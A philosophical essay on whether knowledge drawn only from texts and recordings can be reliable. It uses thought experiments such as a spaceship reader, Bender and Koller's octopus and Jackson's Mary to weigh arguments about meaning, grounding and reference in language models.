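# Can Knowledge Gained Only from Secondhand Records Be Reliable? Isolated Readers, Their Libraries and Language Models

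## A reader on a spaceship who has never seen a forest

People learn most of what they know about the world secondhand, from texts, pictures and recordings made by others. Nobody alive has heard a debate in the Roman senate, and few of the people who can name the capital of Mongolia have been there. Philosophers have long asked whether someone who knows a subject only from records can answer questions about it correctly, which questions those are, and what that person still lacks compared with someone who has direct experience. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have given these questions practical importance. Early models learned only from enormous collections of writing, though many now also take in images and sound and can run tests of their own.

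In *Large Language Epistemology*, an essay on the website Humble Knowledge, Young (2025) imagines a person in the far future who grew up on a spaceship and has never left it. This person cares a great deal about Earth's forests and wildlife, has an amazing memory, and has spent a lifetime going through a huge library of writing, audio and video about them, but has never had the chance to see, touch, smell or hear a forest in person. Young asks how reliable this reader's knowledge of forests is. He also gave a workshop in Canberra under the same title. The event page, AI CoLab's *Large Language Epistemology*, describes him as a consulting philosopher who had worked on truth, language and knowledge well before language models arrived.

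### The argument and its premise

Young expects the spaceship reader's answers to be highly reliable as long as they stick to what the library contains. If a shipmate asks how long a red deer carries its young, the reader can recall the figure, and the answer is right whenever the library is right. But when the reader draws conclusions about forests that appear nowhere in the library, the reader "will almost certainly come up with things that are a bit odd". In support, Young points out that most people have read or heard about something, felt sure they understood it, then encountered it and found they had badly misunderstood it. Young concludes that the reader may be an expert on the information about forests and wildlife, and that this is different from being an expert on forests and wildlife.

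The argument rests on Young's view that people become reliable by testing. A person has a picture of how some part of the world behaves, such as a theory of how a disease spreads or a hunch about what will happen to a grandmother's favourite vase. They form an expectation from that picture, compare it with what happens, and revise the picture if the two disagree. Toddlers do this by tasting and banging things, cooks by trying the dish, and scientists by experiment. The spaceship reader can form a picture of a forest and draw expectations from it, but never gets to compare them with a real forest.

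A hypothetical reader who has watched ten thousand hours of wildlife films might conclude that a morning's walk in a wood will bring deer, a fox and a hawk taking a pigeon. That would be wrong about most mornings, even though every frame was genuine, because film-makers cut the hours in which nothing happened. A few walks would correct the mistake, but another ten thousand hours of film would only make the reader more confident in it.

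Another reason Young thinks records mislead, even when they contain no false statements, is that a record always holds less information than the thing it describes. No amount of description, photographs or video of Young's house would tell a stranger as much as a visit. A partial description is enough for a friend, who will recognise the house on getting near it. People who write and talk routinely leave out whatever they expect their audience to supply by looking around, or by knowing who is speaking and what they are responding to. The spaceship reader has only the partial description and can never visit the house.

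The reader will almost certainly infer something odd at some point, but so will a forester, because anyone who draws a thousand conclusions about woodland gets some of them wrong. The argument distinguishes the two only if the reader makes more mistakes, or mistakes that are harder to correct, and the essay gives no figures for either. The surprise people often feel on first seeing something they have read about can't replace those figures, because people remember the city that looked nothing like the guidebook and forget the ones that looked about as they expected.

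The word "inference" also covers very different activities. Suppose one volume in the library contains the statement that every oak in a certain wood is more than two hundred years old, and another volume identifies a particular tree in that wood as an oak. No book puts the two together. The reader who does so needs no forest, because the conclusion has to be true if both statements are. The only danger is that one of them is false. Say that each fact in the library has a 98% chance of being right (the figure is invented) and that the errors are independent of one another. Then:

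- two facts are both right about 96% of the time (0.98 × 0.98);
- ten facts are all right about 82% of the time;
- eighteen facts are all right just under 70% of the time.

A reasoner with flawless logic therefore becomes less reliable as the chain of premises grows, and so would a forester working from the same books. The mistake about the morning walk comes instead from guessing about cases outside the sample, and logic can't guarantee that such a guess is right even when every record is accurate. Young's argument is strongest for mistakes of this second kind.

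Foresters learned most of what they know about forests by reading about measurements that other people made. The ship's library is full of such results, so other people have already tested the reader's beliefs many times. Those tests don't seem to cover new inferences, as a defender of Young could point out, but the reader can test some of those on board. For example, the reader can stop a film about beavers halfway, write down what the beavers will do next, and then watch the rest, or read nine annual surveys of a forest and predict the tenth before reading it. This is a version of Young's loop, and it would weed out many bad ideas, but not a mistake that the film-makers and the surveyors share. No amount of this testing would have exposed the error about the morning walk either, unless the library also held a naturalist's diary of mornings on which nothing came.

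So the reliability of the reader's knowledge depends a good deal on how much information about the forest the records preserve. Young grants something close to this for language models. In Young's view, a theory of how words and pictures go together differs in kind from a theory of objects, but the two should mostly agree where the records are accurate. Young still expects differences to emerge. Experiments are needed to find out how large they are, and the essay ends by asking for suggestions of tests.

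The spaceship reader also starts with knowledge that helps in understanding the records. The reader presumably grew up among people and can already speak the language of the books. The reader has also spent a lifetime in a body and knows wet from dry, heavy from light, and how it feels to lean on something that gives way. "The bark is rough" makes sense to someone who has run a hand over a rough surface, even if the surface was a cargo crate. Video shows how a branch moves in the wind and how an owl turns its head. Audio preserves the spoken stress that writing loses, and stress can change what a sentence means. Young mentions a sentence with seven different meanings, depending on which word the speaker stresses.

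The thought experiment therefore leaves open what someone could learn from text alone, let alone from text in an unknown language. It is also an imperfect stand-in for a language model. Young calls the structure of a model's information "very much like" the reader's, but a text-only model, one that has learned from writing without images, sound or sensor data, has had neither the films nor the crate. The essay makes an exception for programs that play chess or Go, since the board is their whole world and they can test anything on it.

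### Acquaintance, description and testimony

Philosophers distinguish knowing a thing by acquaintance from knowing it by description, terms they owe mainly to Bertrand Russell. In *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell (1912) defines acquaintance as direct awareness of something, without relying on inference or knowledge of truths. Someone who looks at a table and touches it is acquainted with the brown color, shape and hardness they perceive. Knowledge by description is knowledge that exactly one thing fits a phrase of the form "the so-and-so". For example, we know that the man with the iron mask existed and we know various facts about him, but we do not know who he was.

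Russell's longest example is Bismarck. People who never met him can know that the first Chancellor of the German Empire was an astute diplomatist, but their assurance must in the end come from something with which they are acquainted. In most cases, Russell writes, this is "a testimony heard or read". So even the most bookish knowledge has a firsthand part, the page read or the voice heard. The spaceship reader, who has never encountered a beech, has firsthand acquaintance with thousands of pages and screens about beeches.

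Russell also orders cases by their distance from acquaintance. Bismarck's friends were as close to him as one person can be to another. People who know of him through history are further away, though one would still say that they know who he was. The man with the iron mask is further still, and the longest-lived of men is last, since nobody knows anything about him except what follows from that phrase. The forests in the ship's library are like Bismarck as known through history. The reader has far more description than is needed to identify a forest, but has never encountered one.

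Russell thought knowledge by description matters chiefly because it takes us past the limits of our private experience. But under what he calls the fundamental principle, we can understand a proposition only if we are acquainted with every constituent of it. The reader on the ship can still understand a lot about forests. "A tall tree with smooth grey bark" breaks down into a shape, a size, a texture and a colour, all of which can be found on a spaceship. The ship may have nothing that smells like leaf mould, in which case the reader can understand a sentence about that smell only through further descriptions ("earthy, a little sweet") whose parts the reader has met elsewhere.

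Russell held that we are acquainted only with what he called sense-data, such as colours, sounds and feels, and never with the physical objects that cause them. In this strict sense, even a forester is not acquainted with a tree, but knows it by description as "the physical object which causes such-and-such sense-data". The forester and the reader then differ only in which sense-data each has had, and a film of a beech supplies some of the same ones as the beech. Most people now use "acquaintance" more loosely, for direct perceptual contact with the thing itself. In this looser sense, the forester is acquainted with forests and the reader is not.

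Like the reader, everyone depends entirely on other people's reports for some things, often including facts about their own lives. Freedman, a philosopher who writes on testimony, lists dates and places from a family history of migration from Russia to Canada and notes that all of these details come from other people. If testimony cannot give knowledge, as Plato suggested, then Freedman does not know where, when or to whom they were born, a conclusion few people would accept. Philosophers disagree about when a hearer may trust a speaker, but hardly any now doubt that people learn from what others tell them.

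Philosophers do dispute whether testimony can generate knowledge or only transmit it, and this bears directly on the spaceship case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists the question among the central ones in the field. When the reader in Young's case repeats a fact, testimony seems only to transmit knowledge. Some zoologist found out how long a red deer carries its young, and the reader passes it on. But when the reader draws a sound inference from two books that nobody else has read together, the reader arrives, from testimony alone, at something none of the witnesses knew.

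### Elms and beeches

A person can know a great deal about a thing and still be unable to recognize it. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted to being someone who "cannot tell an elm from a beech tree", a line that deRosset (2022) quotes in a student handout. Putnam used the example to make a point about meaning. When Putnam said "elm", the word referred only to elms, just as it does when a botanist says it. Yet Putnam's idea of an elm was the same as Putnam's idea of a beech, roughly a large tree that drops its leaves in autumn. So the speaker's idea cannot determine which trees the word refers to.

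Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and reference*, explains the case by a division of linguistic labour. A speaker can learn what a word means without learning any way to recognise the thing it names, because others in the community can recognise it and the speaker can rely on them. A buyer can talk sensibly about gold and leave it to a jeweller to tell whether a ring is made of it. Putnam supposed that every linguistic community has some words of this kind.

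Putnam's example is useful for the spaceship case because it shows the gap between describing a tree and recognising one. Putnam could have recited many true sentences about elms and still failed to recognise one in front of him. He taught at Harvard, in a region where both elms and beeches grow, and must have walked past plenty of each, so acquaintance, in the loose sense, had not taught him to recognise them.

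The spaceship reader might well do better, since contact with trees is neither necessary nor sufficient for recognising them. The library's photographs show that an elm leaf is usually lopsided at the base with a toothed edge, while a European beech leaf is more even with a wavy edge. On a first day in the woods, the reader would probably identify some trees correctly. Others would be harder, such as a bare tree in January, one with its lowest leaves twenty metres up, or a sick tree unlike any in the photographs. We would have to test how far practice on pictures carries over to real trees.

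### One method, many reliabilities

Philosophers use the word "reliable" in a fairly exact sense that we can apply to the spaceship reader's knowledge. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified by the process that produced it. A process is reliable to the extent that the beliefs it yields tend to be true, so seeing something close by in good light is reliable and wishful thinking is not. We can measure a process's reliability by applying it to a set of questions and calculating the share of its answers that are true.

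On Goldman's view, a person can be reliable without knowing it or being able to explain why. Other philosophers also require a knower to have some ability to reflect on the grounds of a belief. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2025) tries to combine reliability and reflection, and argues that language models transmit information reliably but lack reflective justification. The spaceship reader has at least some reflective justification, because someone with an excellent memory can usually tell what they read from what they worked out, and can warn the listener about the difference.

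The spaceship reader's reliability depends heavily on the mix of questions, even when the reader's knowledge stays the same. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 98% of the facts the reader repeats are true, and 70% of the reader's inferences. If nine questions in ten ask for a fact in the library and one in ten calls for an inference, the reader gets 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 70, or 95.2%, of the answers right. If the questions are split evenly, the result is 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 70, or 84%. In general, if *q* is the share of questions that call for inference, the reader gets 98 − 28*q* percent right.

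The mix can even change which of two people is right more often. A forester, also invented, has an ordinary memory for facts in books (85% right) and good judgement about woods (90% right).

| Share of questions that call for inference | Spaceship reader | Forester |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 85% |
| One in ten | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| Half | 84% | 87.5% |
| All | 70% | 90% |

The two are equally reliable when about 39% of the questions require inference. When the share is lower, the person who has never seen a tree is more reliable on forests. A quiz-setter and a landowner could therefore both be right to consult different people.

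This raises what philosophers call the generality problem. A belief comes from a particular episode of reading and thinking, but we can describe that episode in many ways. We could say the reader was consulting a library, a field guide, or a field guide to the bark of European trees, or was extending a table of figures past its last row. Each description picks out a different class of beliefs, with its own proportion of true ones. If the description is narrow enough to cover only one answer, the reliability is either 100% or zero, which doesn't help. If it is as wide as "learning from records", it groups beliefs about the gestation of deer with beliefs about the walk in the wood. Goldman's theory needs a way to choose among the descriptions, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

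In practice, anyone who reports a figure for reliability should also state the range of questions it covers. Even then, the figure treats all mistakes alike. A reader who is right about 95.2% of questions gets the same score whether the mistakes are about the names of beetles or about which mushrooms are safe to eat.

### Five abilities

Whether the reader knows about forests has no single answer, for much the same reason. As the elm and beech example showed, someone can have one kind of competence about trees without another. It is more useful to ask about each ability separately and give each its own test. Suppose the ship reaches Earth and a forester takes the reader out for a day.

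1. Repeating what is in the records. The forester asks for facts that stand in the library, such as the gestation of the red deer, and checks them against the books. The reader should do very well and will often beat the forester.

2. Inferring what is not in them. The forester points to a clearing and asks what will be growing there in ten years if the deer stay out. No book describes this clearing. A fence and some patience would settle who was right. This is where Young expects the reader to slip, although the chance of a slip should depend on whether the answer follows from known facts or stretches beyond them.

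3. Recognising the thing when it is met. The forester asks for an elm. The reader has to walk up to one, and a faultless description of elms earns no marks.

4. Knowing what it is like to perceive it. Russell wrote that a person who sees a colour knows it "perfectly and completely", and that further truths about the colour do not improve that knowledge. The reader has had something of the look and sound of forests from recordings, though on a screen and through a loudspeaker. The smell of the ground after rain is new. Philosophers dispute whether the reader learns a fact on smelling it or gains something of another kind, and a test is hard to devise, since the reader may already have been able to say everything about the smell that the forester can.

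5. Detecting errors in the records. Part of this is possible on board. If two field guides give different flowering months for the same plant, at least one is wrong about the place it describes, and the reader can look for a third book or ask which author had been there. Young holds that the reliability of a language model can at best equal that of the literature behind it. That is true of anyone who only repeats. A reader who notices contradictions and settles most of them correctly will end up more accurate than the average book on the shelf. An error common to all the books is much harder to catch. If every volume on the ship gives the wrong month for bluebells, and nothing else in the library bears on the matter, the reader will go on giving the wrong month until somebody lands in spring.

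## Learning Thai from a library, and an octopus on a cable

The reader on the spaceship could at least understand the books. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asks in the 2023 essay *Thought experiment in the National Library of Thailand* what a person could learn from a library in a language they do not know. *Trip to the library* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, quotes long passages from the essay.

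Bender asks people to think of a language they do not speak, in a script they cannot read and whose characters do not stand for ideas, which for many people could be Thai. They then imagine being in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and access to every book except those that contain illustrations or any writing not in Thai. Somebody looks after their physical needs, but they have nobody to talk to. Bender asks whether they could learn to understand written Thai, and how.

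An illustrated encyclopedia would help, but Bender has removed it, along with scientific articles that print English loanwords in English spelling. Counting the most common strings might pick out the Thai equivalents of "and" or "to", although this is harder because Thai does not put spaces between words. Bender points out that anyone who succeeded would be using what they already knew about languages, and would still know very little about the content of the books. Recognizing a translation of a familiar book from its layout also depends on outside knowledge. Comparing the shelves would show which strings are typical of each subject, but not what any of them means. Bender grants that the visitor could become very good at recognizing reasonable strings of Thai, and might even write something that a Thai speaker could make sense of. In Bender's view, the visitor would still not know Thai and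 could not get at the knowledge in the library.

A human visitor might get quite far. In *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, slides for a lecture at a Toronto hospital, Bender (2023) concluded that only the strategies that bring in external information work, which implies that some of them do. Michael Ventris likewise needed external information, as well as the pattern of the signs, to decipher Linear B, a script of Bronze Age Greece and Crete, in 1952. Earlier work, much of it by the classicist Alice Kober, had shown which signs probably shared a consonant or a vowel, though nobody knew what the sounds were. Ventris then guessed that certain words were the names of Cretan towns such as Knossos. The guess gave him the sounds of a few signs, the pattern let him work out others, and the language turned out to be Greek.

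### The octopus

The Thai library updates an older story. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands. Each finds a telegraph left by earlier visitors, and they start messaging each other through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot visit or observe the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it predicts B's replies very accurately. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

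O handles small talk well, because small talk only has to be coherent. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, O has no idea what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. But it has noticed that these words appear in the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to reply to messages about those. A may well accept this. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller argue that O would give itself away here.

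Bender and Koller also tried the question on the language model GPT-2, and one of its suggestions was to strap the sticks to one's chest and run away. When given "Three plus five equals" to complete, it never produced eight in five attempts, and they wrote that the sum was probably beyond any model that only predicts text. That prediction was wrong. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a commentary on the debate, reports that GPT-3, which came out the same year and also learned only by predicting text, got sums right and gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear after some coaxing. Bender replied, in the chat of the conference where their paper appeared, that it did not matter much whether O could fool A, and that the story was meant "to show what is missing in O's (and thus modern LM's) input".

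What is missing differs a good deal from one imagined reader to the next.

| | Knows the language of the records | Knows the everyday human world | Has met what the records describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceship reader | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Library visitor | No | Yes | Much of it |
| Octopus | No | No, only the sea | No |
| Text-only model | No | No | No |

The spaceship reader already has a language tied to a world and lacks experience of only one domain. The library visitor has seen rain, money and dogs, and lacks only the connection between them and the Thai words. The octopus has a body and lives in the sea, but it lacks nearly everything else. If it fails, we can conclude little about a person who has read every book on forests in a language they speak.

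### The argument in steps

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents. If *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of intents, meaning is a set *M* of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which people can use the expression *e* to convey the intent *i*:

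*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

One such pair joins the expression "Open the window!" (*e*) to the speaker's wish that the listener open a certain window (*i*). Understanding *e* means working out *i* from it. To do this, the listener combines the words' standing meaning, which stays the same on every occasion, with what they know about the speaker and the situation. *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (Bender, 2025) illustrates the gap between standing meaning and intent with a short conversation. One person wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining, and the other says yes. The first takes this as advice to bring the umbrella, but the other objects that they said no such thing.

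With these definitions, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The meaning of an expression is its link to something outside language, the intents that people use it to convey.
2. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it.
3. A system that learns only from text receives only form.
4. Form alone does not settle which intents, or which things in the world, go with which expressions.
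5. No learner can get from its data what the data leave unsettled.

It follows that a system that learns only from text cannot learn meaning, and so cannot understand what it reads or writes. More text would not help, since the octopus may already listen for as long as it likes. But Bender and Koller accept that if the training data also contain something besides form, such as photographs matched to the sentences, a system could learn as much meaning as those data carry. So the argument does not cover the many current models that learn from pictures with captions.

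*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Denying that meaning is a link to the world

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first premise, complaining that Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that reference is the key to meaning. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", though there is no object to point to for either. Even "postage stamp" is hard to tie to one kind of object, because people would recognise the idea of a stamp made of clear glass, or one larger than a house for posting very large parcels, even if they had never thought of such stamps. On this account, something is a stamp because of its place among other concepts: someone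 pays for it and attaches it to a letter, and somebody else then delivers the letter. Philosophers call this a conceptual role theory of meaning. If it is right, a model that has learned how "stamp", "letter", "payment" and "deliver" are related has already learned a large part of what "stamp" means.

Some of these examples don't count against Bender and Koller, who define meaning by intents. Intents may concern an abstract world or one that exists only in the speaker's mind, so a word without a referent fits their definition. The stamp is a better example because its relations seem to be what matters about it, and text is full of relations.

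Piantadosi and Hill also explain why text might reveal them. People produce text by using their concepts, just as gravity produces the motion of the moon, and a theorist can work back from the motion to the gravity. They also point to a mathematical result that repeated measurements of a single quantity are sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system that has many dimensions and changes over time. A long string of words might likewise carry the shape of the thinking behind it. But the reconstruction recovers the system's shape only up to stretching and bending, and it doesn't show which physical quantity each direction stands for.

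In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise a related difficulty for any account that explains meaning only through relations between words. Indefinitely many networks of words could be internally consistent, so whatever picks out the one that fits the actual world must involve that world.

The two sides disagree less than their dispute over the word "meaning" suggests. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus could not find a coconut, because its concept of one doesn't include what it looks like. Bender and Koller accept that a model learns something useful from text, which they call a reflection of meaning. On the abilities that matter for the spaceship reader, both sides think the octopus could not recognize the things it has learned about, and they disagree over what to call its other abilities.

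### One understanding or several

When somebody with an armful of boxes shouts "door!", a bystander could show understanding by using the word correctly in a sentence, pointing to the door, or seeing that the person wants help and opening it. In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) use this example against the second premise. They argue that understanding is a family of abilities, and that Bender and Koller treat one of them, grasping what a speaker wants, as the whole. Language models are built for a different ability in that family, mastery of how expressions combine and replace each other.

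Sahlgren and Carlsson also doubt that anyone can say in advance what language cannot teach. Their version of the octopus taps the transatlantic internet cable and reads all the text in the world's web traffic for twenty years. They think it might well produce a decent answer about sticks and bears, because it would have read plenty about both, even though it could not recognise either. If intentions affect what people write, the effect is in the writing, and a learner can pick it up. An intention that left no trace in the signal could not reach a human listener either.

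The last step is unjustified, because human listeners have more than the signal; they also see the boxes. Still, the larger octopus explains GPT-3's success better than Bender and Koller's reply about quantity does. They argued that O would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies because people always have something new to say, but a system that generalises does not need to memorise them. The octopus on the small cable fails largely because the two islanders' messages contained little about bears.

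### What Thai number words give away

A short example from Thai makes it easier to judge premise 4, that form does not settle what words are about. In Roman letters, the Thai words for one to ten are *nueng, song, sam, si, ha, hok, chet, paet, kao, sip*. Suppose the library visitor can tell where words begin and end, even though Thai is written without spaces between them.

These words recur in the same order. After *sip* the lists continue with *sip et, sip song, sip sam*, and later with *sam sip, sam sip et, sam sip song*. The visitor can work out that *sam* has a different function before *sip* (as in thirty) than after it (as in thirteen). The books have *yi sip* where the pattern would give *song sip*, so *yi* must replace *song* there, and *et* must be the form *nueng* takes at the end of a compound. With these rules the visitor could continue a list further than any book in the library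 does.

Thai children learn their multiplication tables as strings of three words: *song nueng song, song song si, song sam hok*. A visitor who knew the order of the words would soon notice that the third word moves two places along that order with each line. The visitor could then fill in lines missing from a damaged book and mark *song sam ha* as a misprint, all without suspecting that the words are numbers.

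Multiplication tables alone would not be enough to work out which number word is which, even if they went on for ever. If two and three are swapped throughout, every true line becomes another true line, provided that four is also swapped with nine, ten with fifteen, and so on. Two times two is four becomes three times three is nine, and two times five is ten becomes three times five is fifteen. The visitor therefore could not tell from the tables which word meant two and which meant three. The counting order settles this, because it has a first member and exactly one next member after each, so no two words can be swapped without changing the order. The visitor can therefore work out the complete role of every number word in arithmetic.

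If meaning is conceptual role, there may be little more to the meaning of *song* than its place in this order. But the same order would fit the floors of a tall building or the kings of a long dynasty. If someone put five mangoes in front of the visitor and asked in Thai how many there were, the visitor could not work out the answer, *ha*, from the pattern alone. A human visitor would still find it by using outside knowledge to guess that a list like this must be for counting, and that one correct guess would be enough to understand the whole system.

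Much the same is true of place names. Suppose a road table gives the distances between three towns as 300, 400 and 500 kilometres. The towns then form a right-angled triangle, and with more towns the visitor could draw a map. A visitor who didn't know how long a kilometre is wouldn't know the map's scale. One who took the Thai word for "east" to mean "west", and likewise swapped "left" and "right" and other such pairs, would draw a mirror image of Thailand and never find a contradiction. But anybody who remembered the outline of the country could lay it over the map and read off the names of the towns.

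So premise 4 is correct as it stands, but text may leave little unsettled. *To Dissect an Octopus* makes the same point with colours. Suppose O has learned from the cable where every colour word lies between light and dark, between warm and cool, and between saturated and washed out, without knowing what these six terms mean. It climbs ashore, and A shows it an example of each of the six. O can now pick out lavender, which nobody has shown it, and it seems to have learned the word partly under water and partly on land. Bender said similarly in the conference chat that a learner with a "toe hold" somewhere can in principle combine it with the structure of the language "to get a long ways", though she added that this might not be easy and that such systems might not exist.

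Records may sometimes contain clues that connect their symbols to what they mean. Bender and Koller imagined a model that had read all the public Java code but never seen a program run. They argued that it could not learn what the programs do. Colleagues pointed out that such code includes tests, in which programmers write down what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller conceded that the meaning of Java might be learnable from these tests, but only by a learner designed with the ability to recognise and interpret them. *To Dissect an Octopus* replies that a system trained to predict the next piece of code would also have to predict the results in the tests, so it might learn to use them without that built-in ability. Java is an unusually favourable case, however, because what a program returns can itself be written down, unlike a physical object such as a coconut.

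### Words that refer on credit

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, object to the third premise. They argue that the text a model learns from is more than bare form, because every word in it has a history that leads back to things. They compare ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand with a student, Luke, who sends it as a text message. The only sentence Luke has ever read about Peano was false, since Gödel proved the theorem. Luke's message is still about Peano, and therefore false, because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to the man. The ants don't belong to it, so their pattern isn't about anybody. Putnam's example of elms and beeches works the same way. If a model also belongs to the community, its words refer, however little experience it has. Mandelkern and Linzen leave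 open whether it does belong, but think the usual reasons for denying it are weak.

Mandelkern and Linzen also say that their question differs from Bender and Koller's. They ask whether a model's words are linked to anything, while Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn what words are linked to. Both could be right, since the library visitor who copies out a Thai sentence about Bangkok may well have produced a sentence about Bangkok without knowing it.

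*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives the main reply, which draws on the philosopher Saul Kripke's view that a speaker borrows the reference of a name only by intending to use it as others do. A model without such an intention would be closer to the ants. Mandelkern and Linzen, who had expected this objection, agree that some such intention may be necessary. But they argue that it can't be demanding, because small children refer to things without any thoughts about speech communities. They leave it to the philosophy of mind to determine whether a model can have even an undemanding intention.

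Borrowed reference helps make what someone learns from records reliable, but only to a limited extent. An answer has to be about something to be true or false, so without reference there would be no share of true answers to measure. But people can pick up a word's reference from their community without learning anything about the thing itself. Luke's sentence, for example, refers successfully but is wrong.

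### Grounding through feedback

The question of how words get connected to things goes back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 called it the symbol grounding problem. Harnad imagined learning Chinese, with no other language to start from, out of a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead to more strings that needed defining, and the learner would go round and round. Coelho Mollo and Millière take up the problem for language models, which turn words into long lists of numbers called vectors. They find that researchers use "grounding" for at least five different connections:

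- referential: between a representation and the thing in the world that it is about;
- sensorimotor: between a word and stored sights, sounds and movements;
- relational: between a word and other words;
- communicative: between two speakers who make sure that they mean the same;
- epistemic: between a word and a store of facts.

Only the first of the five connects representations to the world. The other four connect representations to other representations or assume that someone's representations already have content. This is true even of sensory information. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do over their lives, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. The model would have far more sensory information than text offers, but it would get that information secondhand, just as a language model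 gets its text.

They think referential grounding requires an internal state to meet two conditions. It must carry information about something in the world, as smoke does about fire, though the chain of causes may be long. It must also be there because carrying that information helped the system succeed at something. Cells in the visual part of the brain that respond to edges meet both conditions, since evolution favoured them for detecting edges. The second condition also explains how a state can be mistaken. A cell that fires when there is no edge has failed to perform its function, but smoke has no function, so smoke without fire is not a mistake.

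Text meets the first condition, because people who live in the world wrote it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that models meet the second mainly through the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. People rate the model's answers, partly for accuracy, and the training strengthens whatever in the model led to the better ones. The model then keeps internal states because they carry information about how things are. This part of the reply hardly affects Bender and Koller's argument, since a model trained on such ratings has learned from more than form, and they never claimed that their argument covers that case. Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and suggest, more tentatively, that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, as when a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game comes to keep track of the board.

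Ratings connect a model to the world imperfectly, because a rater can reward an answer only for seeming true. Where most raters share a mistake, the training favours states that carry information about the mistake. *To Dissect an Octopus* raises a similar worry about training on text. True statements overlap heavily with common beliefs and with what encyclopedias and newspapers report, and there is no evident reason a model would distinguish them. Feedback from a test whose result depends on the world, rather than on a rater's opinion, would be better in this respect.

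The argument continued in 2026, when the final version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper came out and they wrote a post about it for the Brains Blog. They now find the most interesting cases in robots whose training connects seeing, acting and succeeding. A commenter objected that a thermometer also tracks temperature but understands nothing, and that no amount of added causal detail would change this. But they had written in the post that content does not entail understanding, so the objection is to a claim they did not make. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

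### Thinkers without senses

Bender and Koller's octopus can feel and see, but nothing connects its sensations to the words on the cable. Their argument doesn't require the stronger claim that a mind needs senses to understand anything, though many readers draw that conclusion. They also stress interaction, and cite evidence that infants pick up the sounds of Mandarin from a person in the room but not from television.

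David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, disputed the stronger claim in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, an address published in 2023. He argues that there could in principle be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has no capacity to sense. He rejects the argument that language models cannot think or understand because they lack senses, but he does not claim that they do think or understand.

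Mandelkern and Linzen describe someone who comes close to this. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, and his only contact with the outside world is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. In time he uses it competently and writes messages such as "Get me out of here!" They suspect most people would say that Izzy had joined the language community. People may react this way partly because Izzy is human. He wants to get out, and readers easily credit him with an inner life that they would hesitate to attribute to a program.

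In 2021 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, likened language models to Deafblind people and cited Helen Keller's writings to show that no single sense is necessary for forming concepts. Bender answers that Agüera y Arcas cannot show that models have inner lives or relationships as people do, and that the comparison demeans Deafblind people by likening them to something plainly not human. Keller's case is also weaker evidence than it seems, because she learned words from a teacher who spelled them into her hand while she touched the things they named. She therefore had the connection between words and things that the octopus lacks.

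Chalmers thinks that a pure thinker, lacking senses, could think significantly less than people can. It could perhaps do all the arithmetic in the Thai schoolbooks, but it is much less clear that it could think anything about the yellow of a mango beyond how the word "yellow" relates to the other colour words.

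## Mary, who studied colour without seeing it

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson built a famous argument on an imagined scientist named Mary. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) describes her as a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television monitor. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision and acquires all the physical information there is about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. She knows which wavelengths from the sky reach the retina, and how they act through the nerves and vocal cords to make someone say "The sky is blue". Jackson asks whether she will learn anything when she leaves the room or gets a colour television.

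Jackson thought it obvious that she would, and concluded that physicalism is false. Physicalism is the view that the world is entirely physical, so that anyone who knew all the physical facts would know all the facts. The word "physical" covers a lot here, including completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology and everything about what causes what. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, sets the argument out like this:

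1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Her knowledge of other people is still incomplete at that point, since getting out teaches her something about them.
3. So there are truths about other people, and about herself, that the physicalist story leaves out.

Nobody disputes that Mary has a new experience when she first sees a tomato, and while she was in the room there were no facts about her own experience of red for her to miss. The argument therefore concerns other people's experiences. Jackson claims that these had a feature all along that was obvious to the people having them, and that Mary studied their brains for years without knowing about it. Philosophers call such features qualia, and other examples are the hurtfulness of a pain and the smell of a rose.

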